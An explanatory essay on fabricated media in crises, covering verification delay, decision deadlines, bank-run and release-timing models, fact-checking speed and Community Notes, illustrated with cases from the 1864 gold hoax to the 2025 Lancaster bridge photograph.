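# Fabricated media in fast-moving crises: timing, verification delay and ways to pause a decision

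## What a crisis window is

A crisis window is the period in which a group must act on a reported event before anyone can check the report. In early December 2025 a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England, and a photograph that seemed to show heavy damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The photograph was fake and the bridge was intact, but 1News (2025) reported delays to 32 services.

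Larger cases work in much the same way. Traders, generals, crowds and voters sometimes have to act before anyone has verified a picture or recording, and a fake that would be harmless a day later can do damage in the meantime. The amount of damage depends on how fast the group has to decide, how fast somebody can establish the truth, and whether the group can reverse its decision.

### Fakes, old footage and false denials

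Synthetic media is images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. In the narrow sense, a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines the word more broadly to include objects, places and events, so an AI picture of a broken bridge would count. The narrow sense is more useful in a crisis because it separates fakes that need different checks. A call to the supposed speaker can check a voice recording, while checking the bridge picture means sending someone to look.

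It isn't certain that AI made the Lancaster picture. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, called it AI-generated in a written answer to Parliament, but *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, describes its origin as unverified and the use of AI as only suspected. The distinction didn't matter to Network Rail. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) similarly concludes from two efforts to set common rules for synthetic media that low-tech manipulation may do just as much harm as AI manipulation.

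The easiest method is to recycle footage, presenting real images or video with a false date, place or caption. After a fatal train crash at Urda, Spain, on 28 October 2026, a video circulated that supposedly showed passengers thrown about just before the impact. *Video Does NOT Show Moments Before 2026 Train Crash In Urda, Spain* (Lead Stories, 2026) traced it, the day after the crash, to a Facebook post from February 2020. Software that looks for signs of AI doesn't help with such a video because the pictures are genuine.

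The opposite error is to reject something real. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2018) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. They noted that the false denial becomes more believable as the public comes to understand deepfakes better. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes audiences who, without a liar prompting them, reject truthful but unwelcome material because they believe it is AI-generated.

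### Two clocks

Two clocks start when a suspect item first appears.

The first is the decision time, D. It runs until the group takes its first action that it cannot cheaply undo.

The second runs until the truth reaches the people who are deciding, and it has two parts. The verification delay, V, is the time from the item's first appearance to a reliable public finding that it is true or false. The correction reach time, C, is the further time that the finding needs to get to the deciders. A fake can change a decision when

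D < V + C

The inequality means only that a fake can change the outcome. People may disbelieve it, or they may have been about to do the same thing anyway. Finding out whether it changed the outcome is a separate and harder job.

The second clock is split in two because its parts can differ greatly in length. On 13 January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. According to MPR News (2018), the agency told the governor at 8:09 a.m. that the alert was false, two minutes after it had gone out. The public heard nothing official until 8:20, when the agency posted on Twitter and Facebook. The governor passed that on at 8:24, delayed because he didn't know his Twitter password. The correction went out over the alert system at 8:45.

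So V was 13 minutes, and C was another 25 for anyone who relied on their phone. The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false, yet it left people in fear for 38 minutes. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified to senators for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, that the mobile networks had carried the alert within seconds. The agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert.

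Each of the three times can stretch or shrink.

D is short when waiting looks dangerous or expensive. A depositor who suspects that a bank is failing is worse off at the back of the queue, and a trader who waits for confirmation sells after everyone else. A fake can also shorten D if it seems to show an attack under way. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), citing earlier work on deepfakes in war, lists this loss of decision time among the dangers between states. In an election, everybody knows when the polls close, so whoever releases the fake sets D by choosing when to release it.

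V is short when there is something to compare the item with. In 2018 a doctored image showed Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. In the original she tore up a shooting target, and that original was already in wide circulation, which made the fake quick to expose. V grows when the supposed event is remote or secret, or when the only witnesses are people nobody can reach. There is a standing imbalance too: as *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) puts it in a review of the field, generating a fake costs less than authenticating one thoroughly. Newer image generators probably make this worse. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, point out that several of them can keep the same people and objects consistent across many pictures, so three matching photographs of one explosion are weak evidence that it happened.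 (They infer this from what the vendors' documentation describes. They did not measure misuse.)

C depends mostly on how many people are deciding and where they get their news. It may be the length of a phone call for one commander, or days for several million voters, some of whom will never hear the correction. *Deep Fakes* cites a study of Facebook users in which people who had seen false stories almost never read a fact-check. For them C has no end, and a faster fact-check would not help.

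### Where a defender can act

Someone who wants to protect a decision can check faster, get the correction to the deciders faster, or have them decide later.

Checking faster often means using channels that the faker doesn't control. When Network Rail receives an unconfirmed report, it draws on train drivers, CCTV, sensors on the structure and staff sent to look, according to Lord Hendy's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). An organisation with channels like these can settle the matter for itself well before any public finding, so its V may be far shorter than the public's.

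Another aid is a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file showing its origin and edits. Wu and colleagues caution that a valid record is evidence about the file but does not establish whether the event took place, and that a screenshot can strip the record out. They cite a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China. The video was labeled as AI-generated, but the authorities still detained the publisher because the emergency was false.

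Correcting a false alert faster depends largely on preparation. After the false alert in Hawaii, the FCC's staff recommended that agencies write down a correction procedure beforehand and send corrections over the same systems that carried the alert. On social media, the best-known correction tool is Community Notes, which lets X users write and rate corrections and shows a note once raters with differing views agree on it. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) cites earlier research showing that notes typically arrive 15 to 75 hours after the post, which is too late for most of the decisions discussed here.

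Another option is prebunking, which means warning people about an expected falsehood before it appears. Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) did this in September for a run of invented storm alerts. If prebunking works, decision-makers will already have the correction when the crisis window opens. But someone has to predict the falsehood. That is easier for storms, which come every season, than for coups.

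Deciding later lengthens D. The usual tool is a circuit breaker, a rule agreed in advance that pauses an action or the spread of content when a set condition is met. On US stock exchanges, for example, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index within a day stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the close. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to judge whether the bad news behind the fall is true.

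A crisis protocol is broader. It is a written plan that an institution or platform activates during a declared emergency. *Crisis response protocol* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, recommends that online services prepare one. Ofcom defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that puts public safety in serious danger, and the fuller wording in a UK government memorandum ties that danger to a rise in illegal content or content harmful to children. A bank run that began with a false recording might well fall outside this definition, but the depositors would still be in a crisis window.

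The harm a pause can do depends on what happens if the report is true. Network Rail could wait because a stopped train is safe. If the missile had been real, a family in Honolulu that waited for confirmation could have lost its chance to take shelter. A pause can also be what the faker wants. If the aim in Lancaster was to disrupt the railway, the photograph worked, and even good procedures would have left some of the 32 services disrupted.

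### What a group can take back

D ends at the first action that the group cannot easily undo, so it matters which actions those are. At Lancaster, Network Rail could easily restart stopped trains, but it could not have undone sending a full train over a broken bridge. It stopped the trains at once and let none cross until its staff had checked the bridge, so the convincing fake caused some delays but nothing worse.

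The times below are rough orders of magnitude, and single cases can stray a long way from them.

| Collective decision | Typical decision time | Can the group reverse it? | Cost of reversing, or what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trade | Under a second to a few seconds | Mostly: the price can recover within minutes | Those who sold at the bottom usually keep their loss |
| Bank withdrawal | Minutes to days | Partly: depositors can bring the money back | A bank that ran out of cash may already have closed |
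| Military response | Minutes to hours | An alert, yes; a strike, no | Standing forces down is cheap; deaths are permanent, and the other side may already have answered |
| Street mobilisation | Hours to days | A march, yes; violence, no | A crowd can go home; injuries and deaths remain |
| Vote | Whatever is left before the polls close | Hardly, once officials certify the result | A court may order a rerun, rarely and at great expense |

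Markets are among the settings where a mistaken decision is easiest to recover from. When a false image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread in May 2023, share prices dipped at the same time but soon recovered. Even so, not everyone who traded during the dip got their money back.

The worst rows combine a short decision time with an irreversible action. A strike ordered in ten minutes on false evidence is worse than a mistaken trade made in one second, even though the trader had far less time. Doing nothing should be judged the same way, because a failure to evacuate can be as irreversible as a strike.

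### Earlier warnings and older forgeries

Chesney and Citron first posted their paper in July 2018, when most deepfakes pasted celebrities' faces into pornography. They imagined a false video of a candidate released the day before an election, with enough time for it to circulate but not for the candidate to rebut it. They called such moments "decisional chokepoints", which they defined as "narrow windows of time during which irrevocable decisions are made". Their second example was a professional sports draft, in which showing that a damaging video was fake no longer helps a player once wary teams have picked others.

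Their real example had the opposite outcome. During the French presidential election of 2017, Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some of them and released them all. His team and the press had enough time to expose the flaws, so in the terms above D was longer than V + C. The two professors thought that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". That forecast needs testing against what has happened since.

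The trick is much older than AI. At 3:30 in the morning on 18 May 1864, couriers brought New York's newspapers what looked like an Associated Press dispatch reporting that President Lincoln was calling up another 400,000 men, which suggested that the Civil War was going badly. Museum of Hoaxes' *The Civil War Gold Hoax* explains that the couriers came when the night editors had just gone home and a single foreman at each paper decided what to print until the day staff arrived. Two papers ran the proclamation. Share prices fell and gold rose. The Associated Press denied the dispatch shortly after 11 a.m., and the State Department called it a forgery at 12:30 p.m. By then the forger, a newspaperman named Joseph Howard who had bought gold the day before, had made his profit.

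The forgery was plausible. Lincoln Memorial Shrine's *The Gold Hoax* reproduces a note in which Lincoln called the document a forgery and also said he had signed a paper the night before about drafting 300,000 men.

Other papers received the same envelope and didn't fall for it. Some foremen sent messengers to ask whether neighbouring papers had the story, and held it when they learned that some papers didn't. *Fake News, 1864*, in The Civil War Monitor, reports that the night editor at *The New York Times* left the proclamation out because the envelope was the wrong kind, the handwriting was unfamiliar and the hour was odd. The public finding was still more than seven hours away. The two papers that printed the proclamation were comparatively far from the others, and it seems neither foreman sent anyone to ask.

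## Why a fake is likelier to be acted on in a crisis

A crisis helps a fake in several ways. The simplest is that it makes the reported event believable before anyone has looked at the evidence. The forged proclamation of 1864 got past two foremen partly because Lincoln might well have issued it that week. In a quiet year, they would probably have rejected it.

### Plausibility

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

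new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a recording surfaces in which a general seems to announce a coup. Such a recording would come out 40% of the time if a coup were under way, and 2% of the time, as a hoax, if there were no coup. It is 20 times likelier to appear if there is a coup, so it is fairly strong evidence. In a stable country, where the chance of a coup that day is 1 in 1,000, the recording raises the probability to only about 2%. But if troops have been moving for a week and the chance is already 1 in 10, the recording raises the odds from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%.

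If fakes were four times as common, hoaxers would put out such a recording 8% of the time. The ratio would fall to 5, and the 69% to about 36%.

| Chance of a coup before the recording appears | Belief afterwards, fakes rare (ratio 20) | Belief afterwards, fakes common (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 36% |

People who start by giving a coup a 1 in 10 chance are being reasonable, because a week of troop movements is a reason to expect one. The faker benefits from that expectation without having to create it.

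Whether a person acts on a belief depends on the stakes. If ignoring a true report does four times as much harm as acting on a false one, it makes sense to act on any belief above 20%. The calm public, at 2%, does not act, while the nervous public does, at 69%. The nervous public would still act at 36%, so a general awareness that fakes are common would not have stopped it. Crises also tend to increase the harm of ignoring a true report, which lowers the threshold further.

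A denial is evidence too. Suppose the government's denial is as strong as the recording was, so it divides the odds by 20. The calm public goes back to 1 in 1,000 and forgets the matter, but the nervous public only goes back to 1 in 10, where another equally convincing recording would have the same effect on it as the first.

New evidence has less effect on people with very strong convictions. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (Brody, 2022) gives the example of a decider who is torn 50–50 between two options and becomes 99.7% sure after one fairly clear signal. Someone who had given the option the signal favoured a one-in-a-million chance would end up at about 0.03% after the same signal. Brody uses this to show that people who begin nearly certain of something false can follow Bayes' theorem faithfully and still barely change their minds. A fake therefore has the most effect on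 people who were already half expecting the event. It adds little for those who were already sure of it, and a correction will hardly change their minds.

### Hurry and silence

The best-known formula in the study of rumour dates from 1946. Spiro and Starbird (2023), in *Rumors Have Rules*, still build on it in their framework for judging which rumours are dangerous. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who proposed it, called it the basic law of rumour:

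strength of rumour ∝ importance to the listener × ambiguity of the evidence

A rumour needs both importance and ambiguity, because the two terms multiply. People don't pass on trivial stories, however unclear the facts, and a serious event that everyone can see leaves little to speculate about. A crisis immediately raises importance. It often raises ambiguity too, because censors, damaged networks or cautious officials cut the supply of reliable news just when people want more of it. People then turn to each other instead.

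The law deserves less weight than its name suggests. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, and had no rumour data to derive it from. Later researchers found "importance" hard to measure and complained that the formula left out emotion. Spiro and Starbird add other factors, including trust in official information, the novelty of the story, its emotional charge and the network position of the people who spread it. Researchers also disagree about where ambiguity comes from. *How idle is idle talk*, a review of a century of rumour research, argues that the people exchanging a rumour often create the ambiguity themselves. If so, a prompt official statement will help less than the formula implies, because some listeners will look for reasons to doubt it.

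Hurry also affects individual judgment. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* describes an experiment in which people sorted true headlines from false ones. Those under time pressure got 69.6% right, compared with 72.7% for those without it. Time pressure reduced people's ability to tell true from false but did not change their general inclination to call headlines true, so they made more mistakes without becoming more credulous or more suspicious overall.

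A second study, *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested this outside the laboratory by having participants rate current headlines on their phones through the day. When they had only seven seconds to read, they rated false headlines as more accurate than they did without a time limit, but their ratings of true headlines stayed the same. Some of the increase came from people who moved to a rating of "extremely likely".

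A loss of three percentage points is small, and both experiments used headlines and attached no consequences to the answers. A duty officer watching a video of incoming missiles might do much worse, or, with training, much better. On this evidence, poor judgment under a deadline adds to the danger, but probably less than the fake's plausibility does.

### Acting on a report that nobody believes

So far we have assumed that a person who disbelieves a report will ignore it. That assumption fails when the outcome depends on what other people do, and the classic example is a bank run.

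*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) set out the standard model of bank runs. The numbers here come from a simpler account, *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007). A bank takes $1 from each of 100 depositors and lends the money out. Each dollar lent returns $2 if the loan matures, but only $1 if the bank calls it in early. Then 25 depositors turn out to need their money early, while the other 75 can wait. The bank pays $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early.

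If only those 25 withdraw, the bank calls in $32 of loans. The remaining $68 grows to $136, or about $1.81 for each of the 75 patient depositors. That is more than the $1.28 they would get by withdrawing early, so they wait. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody has a reason to change course.

But the payoff from waiting depends on how many others withdraw. If 50 out of 100 do, each person who waits gets $1.44, which is better than the $1.28 from withdrawing. If 60 do, waiting pays only $1.16. The break-even point is 56.25 withdrawals, and the bank runs out of money by the 79th. So there is a second equilibrium, in which everyone withdraws because they expect everyone else to, and a sound bank fails.

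If a recording circulates in which the bank's chief executive seems to admit that the bank is insolvent, a patient depositor may know for certain that it is fake. She still has to guess how many others will withdraw, and if her answer is 57 or more, she should withdraw too. She may expect withdrawals even if she thinks nobody believes the recording, because depositors may worry about what the others will do. Diamond notes that an unfavourable newspaper story could start a run for this reason even if many readers knew it was inaccurate. In the 1983 paper, the trigger can be almost anything that depositors observe in common, including a run at another bank or even sunspots.

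Small doubts don't do it. A patient depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still waits, which may be why most rumours about banks go nowhere. Diamond concludes that starting a run takes something that nearly all depositors see and believe that the others have seen. A recording that spreads through private messages, with each recipient unsure who else has it, should therefore have less force than the same recording on the evening news. In an anxious week, when depositors already suspect that 50 people will withdraw, a much weaker shove might be enough. (The model has no lasting equilibrium at 50, so this is an extension of it.)

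This makes correction harder than the two-clock rule suggests. Diamond says that once a run has begun, depositors must be convinced that it will stop and know that all the others are convinced too, so it isn't enough for the truth to reach each depositor. A denial has to be as public as the fake was. But a widely publicized denial of an obscure fake may do harm, because everyone then knows that everyone else has heard the story.

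The remedies in the model remove depositors' motive to run without changing what they believe, so no one has to establish whether the recording was genuine. If the bank announces that it will stop paying after a fixed number of early withdrawals, anywhere from 25 to 56 in the example, patient depositors know that their share is safe whatever the others do. They then have no reason to run, and the bank never has to stop paying. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people really need cash. Otherwise it may turn some of them away. Government deposit insurance has the same effect without that drawback, but somebody must be able to levy the taxes behind it.

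Diamond and Dybvig extend the argument to firms that rely on short-term loans, whose lenders may each refuse to renew because they expect the others to refuse. The argument plausibly applies outside finance too. A village that doubts a video of a massacre may still arm itself if it expects the neighbouring village to believe the video. The bank model provides no estimates for such cases, and villages have no equivalent of deposit insurance.

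### What the timing of a release gives away

A faker can choose the moment of release, and a small theoretical literature works out what an alert public should infer from that choice.

The central idea of *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) is a trade-off between credibility and scrutiny. Someone has damaging material about a candidate and wants voters to think badly of the candidate on polling day. The holder knows whether the scandal is real, but voters don't. The holder gets the material at a random time, which voters don't see, and can release it at once, later or never. After the release, voters gradually learn more about it. An early release is more believable because it gives voters more time to find out if the scandal is fake.

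In the equilibrium the paper focuses on, people with a real scandal release it as soon as they have it, because scrutiny helps them. Those with a fake one wait, and some never release it. They can't all wait until the final day, because voters would then dismiss any scandal released that day. But some real scandals do surface late, so voters can't easily tell them from the fakes.

The paper's formulas give the probability that a scandal is real based on when it breaks. In its charts, voters start at 50–50 on whether the candidate is unfit, and a fake that was public for the whole campaign would have about an 86% chance of exposure. With these values, no fakes appear in the first 46% of the campaign, so a scandal released then is certainly real. The probability that a scandal is real is about 58% if it breaks 60% of the way through the campaign, 43% at the three-quarter mark and 34% on the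 last day.

To test the prediction, Gratton and colleagues took 15 scandals that broke in the first terms of US presidents between 1977 and 2008 and classified each as real or fake by what later came to light. The fakes clustered near the election, while the real ones were scattered across the term. Over the whole term, this difference could be chance (p = 0.114). It was much clearer among the 10 scandals in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), but the sample is very small, and the three economists classified the scandals themselves. They also found that companies whose shares later did badly had left investors less time between announcing a flotation and the first day of trading, but they concede that this might reflect when firms needed the money rather than strategy.

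Holden, one of the three, wrote in UNSW's *Vital Signs* (2020) that newspaper readers have more reason to question a bombshell the closer to the vote it appears. He cited the October 1980 claims that President Carter's brother was an agent of influence for Libya. A story released weeks ahead, like the *New York Times* report on Donald Trump's taxes in September 2020, earns some trust because whoever released it left time for others to check it.

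Crises seldom have a fixed date like a polling day, but the prediction also holds when nobody knows exactly when the deadline will fall. Another result is that when fakes take longer to expose, the people holding them release more of them and start sooner. A crisis that overwhelms fact-checkers should therefore bring more fakes as well as slower checks on each one.

The electorate is more trusting in Brody (2019), in *Modelling election dynamics and the impact of disinformation*. Voters receive a noisy stream of information about which candidate is better and update their views by Bayes' theorem. One fake enters the stream and nobody suspects it. Its force builds up after release and also dies away at a rate α, so that a fake released a time s before the vote has, on polling day, a force proportional to

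s × e^(−αs)

A fake has the largest effect when s, the time between its release and the vote, equals 1/α. A fake released on the last day has had no time to build up, and one released very early has faded by the vote. In Brody's example α is 5 per year, so the most damaging time to release a fake is 73 days before the vote. A candidate with 49.5% in the polls then has a 52.8% chance of winning instead of 47.3%. Brody says the parameters are arbitrary, so this increase is an illustration, not an estimate.

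Defenders can use the dependence on α. If a fake loses its force over months, they need to be on guard months before the vote. If it loses its force within a week, the danger comes about a week before. Gratton and colleagues assume a far more suspicious public, but in their model, too, faster exposure makes fakers start later. Better checking therefore pushes fakes into the final days, when there may be no time left to check them. This is still a gain, because a late fake has less time to spread and meets more suspicion, but the last days need a defence other than faster checking.

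*Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) models a single person making one irreversible decision. In its main example, a prosecutor has a circumstantial case that she will drop without direct evidence, and she can wait only so long. A police officer who is convinced of the suspect's guilt wants her to press charges and may be willing to fabricate evidence. Genuine evidence, if it comes, arrives at an unpredictable time and settles the question.

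If the prosecutor waited until a fixed date and believed any evidence that arrived, a dishonest officer would fabricate just before that date. She would anticipate this, so he would fabricate slightly earlier, which she would also anticipate, and so on. The resulting equilibrium has two deadlines. Before the "soft" deadline nobody fabricates, so incriminating evidence is fully reliable. After it, a dishonest officer may fabricate at any moment and the prosecutor may give up at any moment. At the "hard" deadline she certainly gives up.

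The reliability of incriminating evidence drops abruptly at the soft deadline and then climbs back. In one example, the decider starts at 50% confidence, needs 60% to act, discounts the future at 0.1 per period, and at the soft deadline still expects genuine news at a rate of one arrival per period. By the formulas, reliability then falls from 100% to about 63%, barely enough to act on, and returns towards 100% by the hard deadline. It recovers because a dishonest officer would probably have faked evidence already, so each day without evidence makes it more likely that this officer is honest.

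A government weighing an intervention under pressure from an exile group would need to be most cautious when ministers first show signs of losing interest. Boleslavsky's model also implies that, if dishonesty is fairly unlikely, the decider does better by promising in advance to act on any evidence that arrives before the hard deadline, because the dishonest officer then has no reason to rush and genuine evidence has longer to come in. If dishonesty is too likely, waiting for news does not help, and she may as well decide at once.

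A last-minute revelation is the least credible kind in Gratton and colleagues' model, but virtually certain to be genuine in Boleslavsky's. An election has a fixed date, and a fake released just before it escapes most scrutiny, so the faker benefits from waiting. Boleslavsky's prosecutor may drop the case at any moment, so a dishonest officer who waits risks losing his chance. He is certain to have used any fake before the hard deadline, so evidence that arrives then must be genuine. This inference requires a single known suspect. A commander dealing with one informant could use it, but an electorate, a crowd or a market could not, because someone new can always turn up on an open internet. All these models assume that people draw the right inferences, and none has been tested with deepfakes.

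### Vigilance and real footage

A serious objection to much of this is that people become warier in a crisis because they know it attracts fakes, and that a great deal of genuine footage also appears, which leaves less missing information for a fake to supply.

Vigilance helps. In *How to model fake news*, Brody and Meier (2018) simulated voters who knew that fakes might be circulating but couldn't tell which items were fake. That knowledge alone removed much of the effect. However, the simulated voters correctly do a difficult calculation that would be hard for someone following a war on a phone.

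In the Bayes example, vigilance cancels the effect of a crisis only if the likelihood ratio falls by the same factor as the odds of the event have risen. When the chance of a coup goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the odds rise about tenfold, and a public that cut the ratio from 20 to 2 would be no easier to fool than before. When the chance goes to 1 in 10, the odds rise 111-fold, and the ratio would have to drop to about 0.18. A recording of a coup would then have to be more than five times as likely to appear on a day without a coup as on a day with one. The objection is therefore strong for mild crises but weak for severe ones. It doesn't apply to bank runs, because depositors can all be perfectly vigilant and still start a run.

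The point about real footage has better evidence. Factnameh's *The First AI War*, an account by an Iranian fact-checking organisation in Canada, published by the European Digital Media Observatory, covers the Israeli strikes of June 2025. When explosions were reported in Tehran on 13 June, Factnameh's staff expected the usual flood of old pictures with new captions but found none. Residents were posting so much graphic footage of their own that it left no gap for old pictures to fill. Instead, people falsely called real photographs fake. Some claimed that a picture of a corpse in the rubble, taken in Tehran, came from Syria.

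Fakes came within a day, after Iran had fired back, and many were AI-made scenes of destruction in Israel. The location probably matters, because Tehran's residents could photograph Tehran, but few people in the Iranian audience could see for themselves what had happened in Tel Aviv or whether a jet had come down in a desert. Factnameh reports what its staff came across and gives no count, so "none" may mean none that spread far enough to notice. Still, its report fits the rumour formula, in which even an important event produces little rumour if there is little ambiguity about it.

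It also suggests a free check, which is to look for other clips. Where thousands of people carry cameras, a real explosion should produce many clips from different angles. Suppose the nervous public, starting from a belief of 1 in 10, has still seen only one clip an hour after an alleged explosion in a city centre. If that would happen after 4% of real explosions, and a hoaxer would produce a lone clip 2% of the time when nothing had happened, the ratio is 2 and belief rises to about 18%. The same clip from a remote border post would be stronger evidence, because no one would expect a second.

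But wariness lowers belief in genuine recordings as much as in fakes. In the coup example, the warier public would also be only 36% sure that a real announcement was genuine, so anyone who needed to be half sure before leaving the capital would stay. According to Factnameh, many people online dismissed a genuine video of a rocket hitting a busy Tehran street and throwing cars into the air as AI-generated propaganda for the regime.

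## How long verification takes

How long it takes to verify a suspected fake depends mostly on who checks it. The organisation a fake concerns is often the quickest, since it may already know the truth. Officials denied the fake Pentagon explosion of 2023 in about 20 minutes, though a 2024 recording imitating the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., took longer to answer. When no such organisation exists, or the public doesn't trust it, people depend on professional fact-checkers or other users.

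### Professional fact-checkers

The best baseline for the speed of professional fact-checkers comes from the November 2022 US midterm elections. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) studied 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that academic monitors had logged on Twitter, now X. They searched Google for fact-checks of each rumour, as a voter might, and kept those from sources with a good record. They then compared the date of each rumour's first post with the date of its earliest fact-check.

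Fact-checkers had covered 63 of the 135 rumours, or 47%. The median delay for those 63 was four days, and the delay was more than a week for 32% of them. By the time the typical first fact-check came out, 79% of the posts about the rumour had already appeared. Posts that linked to a fact-check made up 1.2% of the discussion, so corrections were also slow to reach people.

Popularity had little to do with which rumours fact-checkers covered. They checked all nine claims that the results were statistically improbable, but only six of the 32 claims that something had stopped people from voting. Anyone can test a claim about vote totals against the published counts, but a story about a voter at one polling station may depend on one person's account. Fact-checkers also covered 58% of the rumours that began after the election but only 37% of those that began before it, when a correction could still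 have informed someone's vote.

The United States has more fact-checking organisations than any other country, so most places probably did worse. The figures are four years old but remain a standard reference, and *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) still cites the four-day median. Single checks can be much faster. Lead Stories traced the recycled video of the Urda train crash within a day. A day is still too slow for a market or a military alert, but it may be quick enough for an election if the fake appears a week before the vote.

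### Why Community Notes take hours

X publishes the notes and ratings that its contributors submit, so researchers can time each step. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. Among posts that eventually received a helpful note, the median wait from post to visible note was 15.3 hours. The average was 65.7 hours because a minority took much longer. Notes were therefore well ahead of the fact-checkers' four days, although their speed depends partly on fact-checkers' work, since about a third of notes cite a fact-checking source.

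In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) timed 30,791 notes on health claims. For half of the posts, it took more than 10.4 hours for someone to write a first note, and for one in ten it took more than 49 hours.

The note then stays hidden until enough contributors have rated it. In the health data, the first verdict (helpful or not helpful) came a median of 7.2 hours after the first note, and one in ten took more than 76 hours. So writing a note typically takes longer than rating it, except in the slowest cases. Most notes (87.9%) never got a verdict.

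The ratings also have to come from people who usually disagree. X's software does this by predicting how each rater will judge each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is the rater's own generosity. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion that the software infers from past ratings. The remainder, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. If only people on one side rate a note helpful, the software attributes their ratings to f_u × f_n and i_n hardly changes. Helpful ratings from both sides raise i_n because a shared viewpoint can't explain them. X shows the note when i_n reaches 0.40 and the note passes several other tests.

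The software also discounts notes that have few ratings. Laprevotte works out the size of the discount. If k people have rated a note, and on average they rated it r̄ higher than the rest of the formula predicts, then

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

This is like giving every new note about nine imaginary raters who are indifferent to it. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. For the note to appear, r̄ has to be at least 0.76 with 10 real ratings, 0.58 with 20 and 0.44 with 100. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at X, also put the practical minimum at about 10 ratings in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

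Without the discount, a few friends could publish a note within minutes, and a faker could use that to discredit genuine footage. But the discount also makes accurate notes wait for more raters, who may never come. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes whose ratings were good enough but too few. Among those at least six months old, 44% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

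He proposes publishing a note when its ratings are stronger, on every measure he tracks, than those of several notes X has already published. He replayed 857,256 notes under this rule. It would have published 35,945 notes that X had not, but for notes that both systems published, it would have saved a median of only 0.9 hours. Most of the delay comes from waiting for someone to write a note and then for others to rate it, and a better formula can't do much to shorten that wait.

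### What a late note can still do

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They estimated how each of these 6,757 posts would have fared without the note by taking a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average's reposts, likes, replies and views matched the real post's until the note appeared. Any later gap is the estimated effect of the note.

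After a note appeared, reposts grew 46% less than they would have otherwise. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%, since most of the reposting had already happened. Speed made a large difference:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in reposts after the note | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
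| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Even in the fastest group, about three quarters of the reposts still happened. Views fell less than reposts, by 5.5% over the life of the average post, so most of the people who would have seen the false claim still saw it. In the slowest group, views grew faster after the note, perhaps because it drew attention to an old post. Slaughter and colleagues warn that the comparison between fast and slow notes shows only an association, because the posts that got fast notes may have differed in other ways. Notes raising concerns about altered media were associated with some of the largest reductions.

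*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites an average repost half-life of 6.25 hours, meaning that a post gets half of its reposts in that time. As a rough calculation, if reposting keeps halving at the same rate, a post will already have about 10% of its reposts when a note appears after one hour, about half after six hours and about 82% after 15.3 hours.

### Have AI writers shortened the wait?

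Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes. Human contributors rate them like any other notes and still decide which ones appear. This should help with writing notes, but it could slow down rating if the same volunteers had many more notes to rate.

The growing number of AI-written notes has not slowed verdicts so far. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers the first seven months, during which AI programs went from writing 93 notes in September 2025 to about 8,000 a month in early 2026. The median time from writing a note to its verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AI notes waited longer at first, but both medians fell, and by early 2026 both were close to 5 hours. The medians for the last month are probably a little too low, because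 Purnell downloaded the data on 23 March, before the slow verdicts on that month's notes had arrived.

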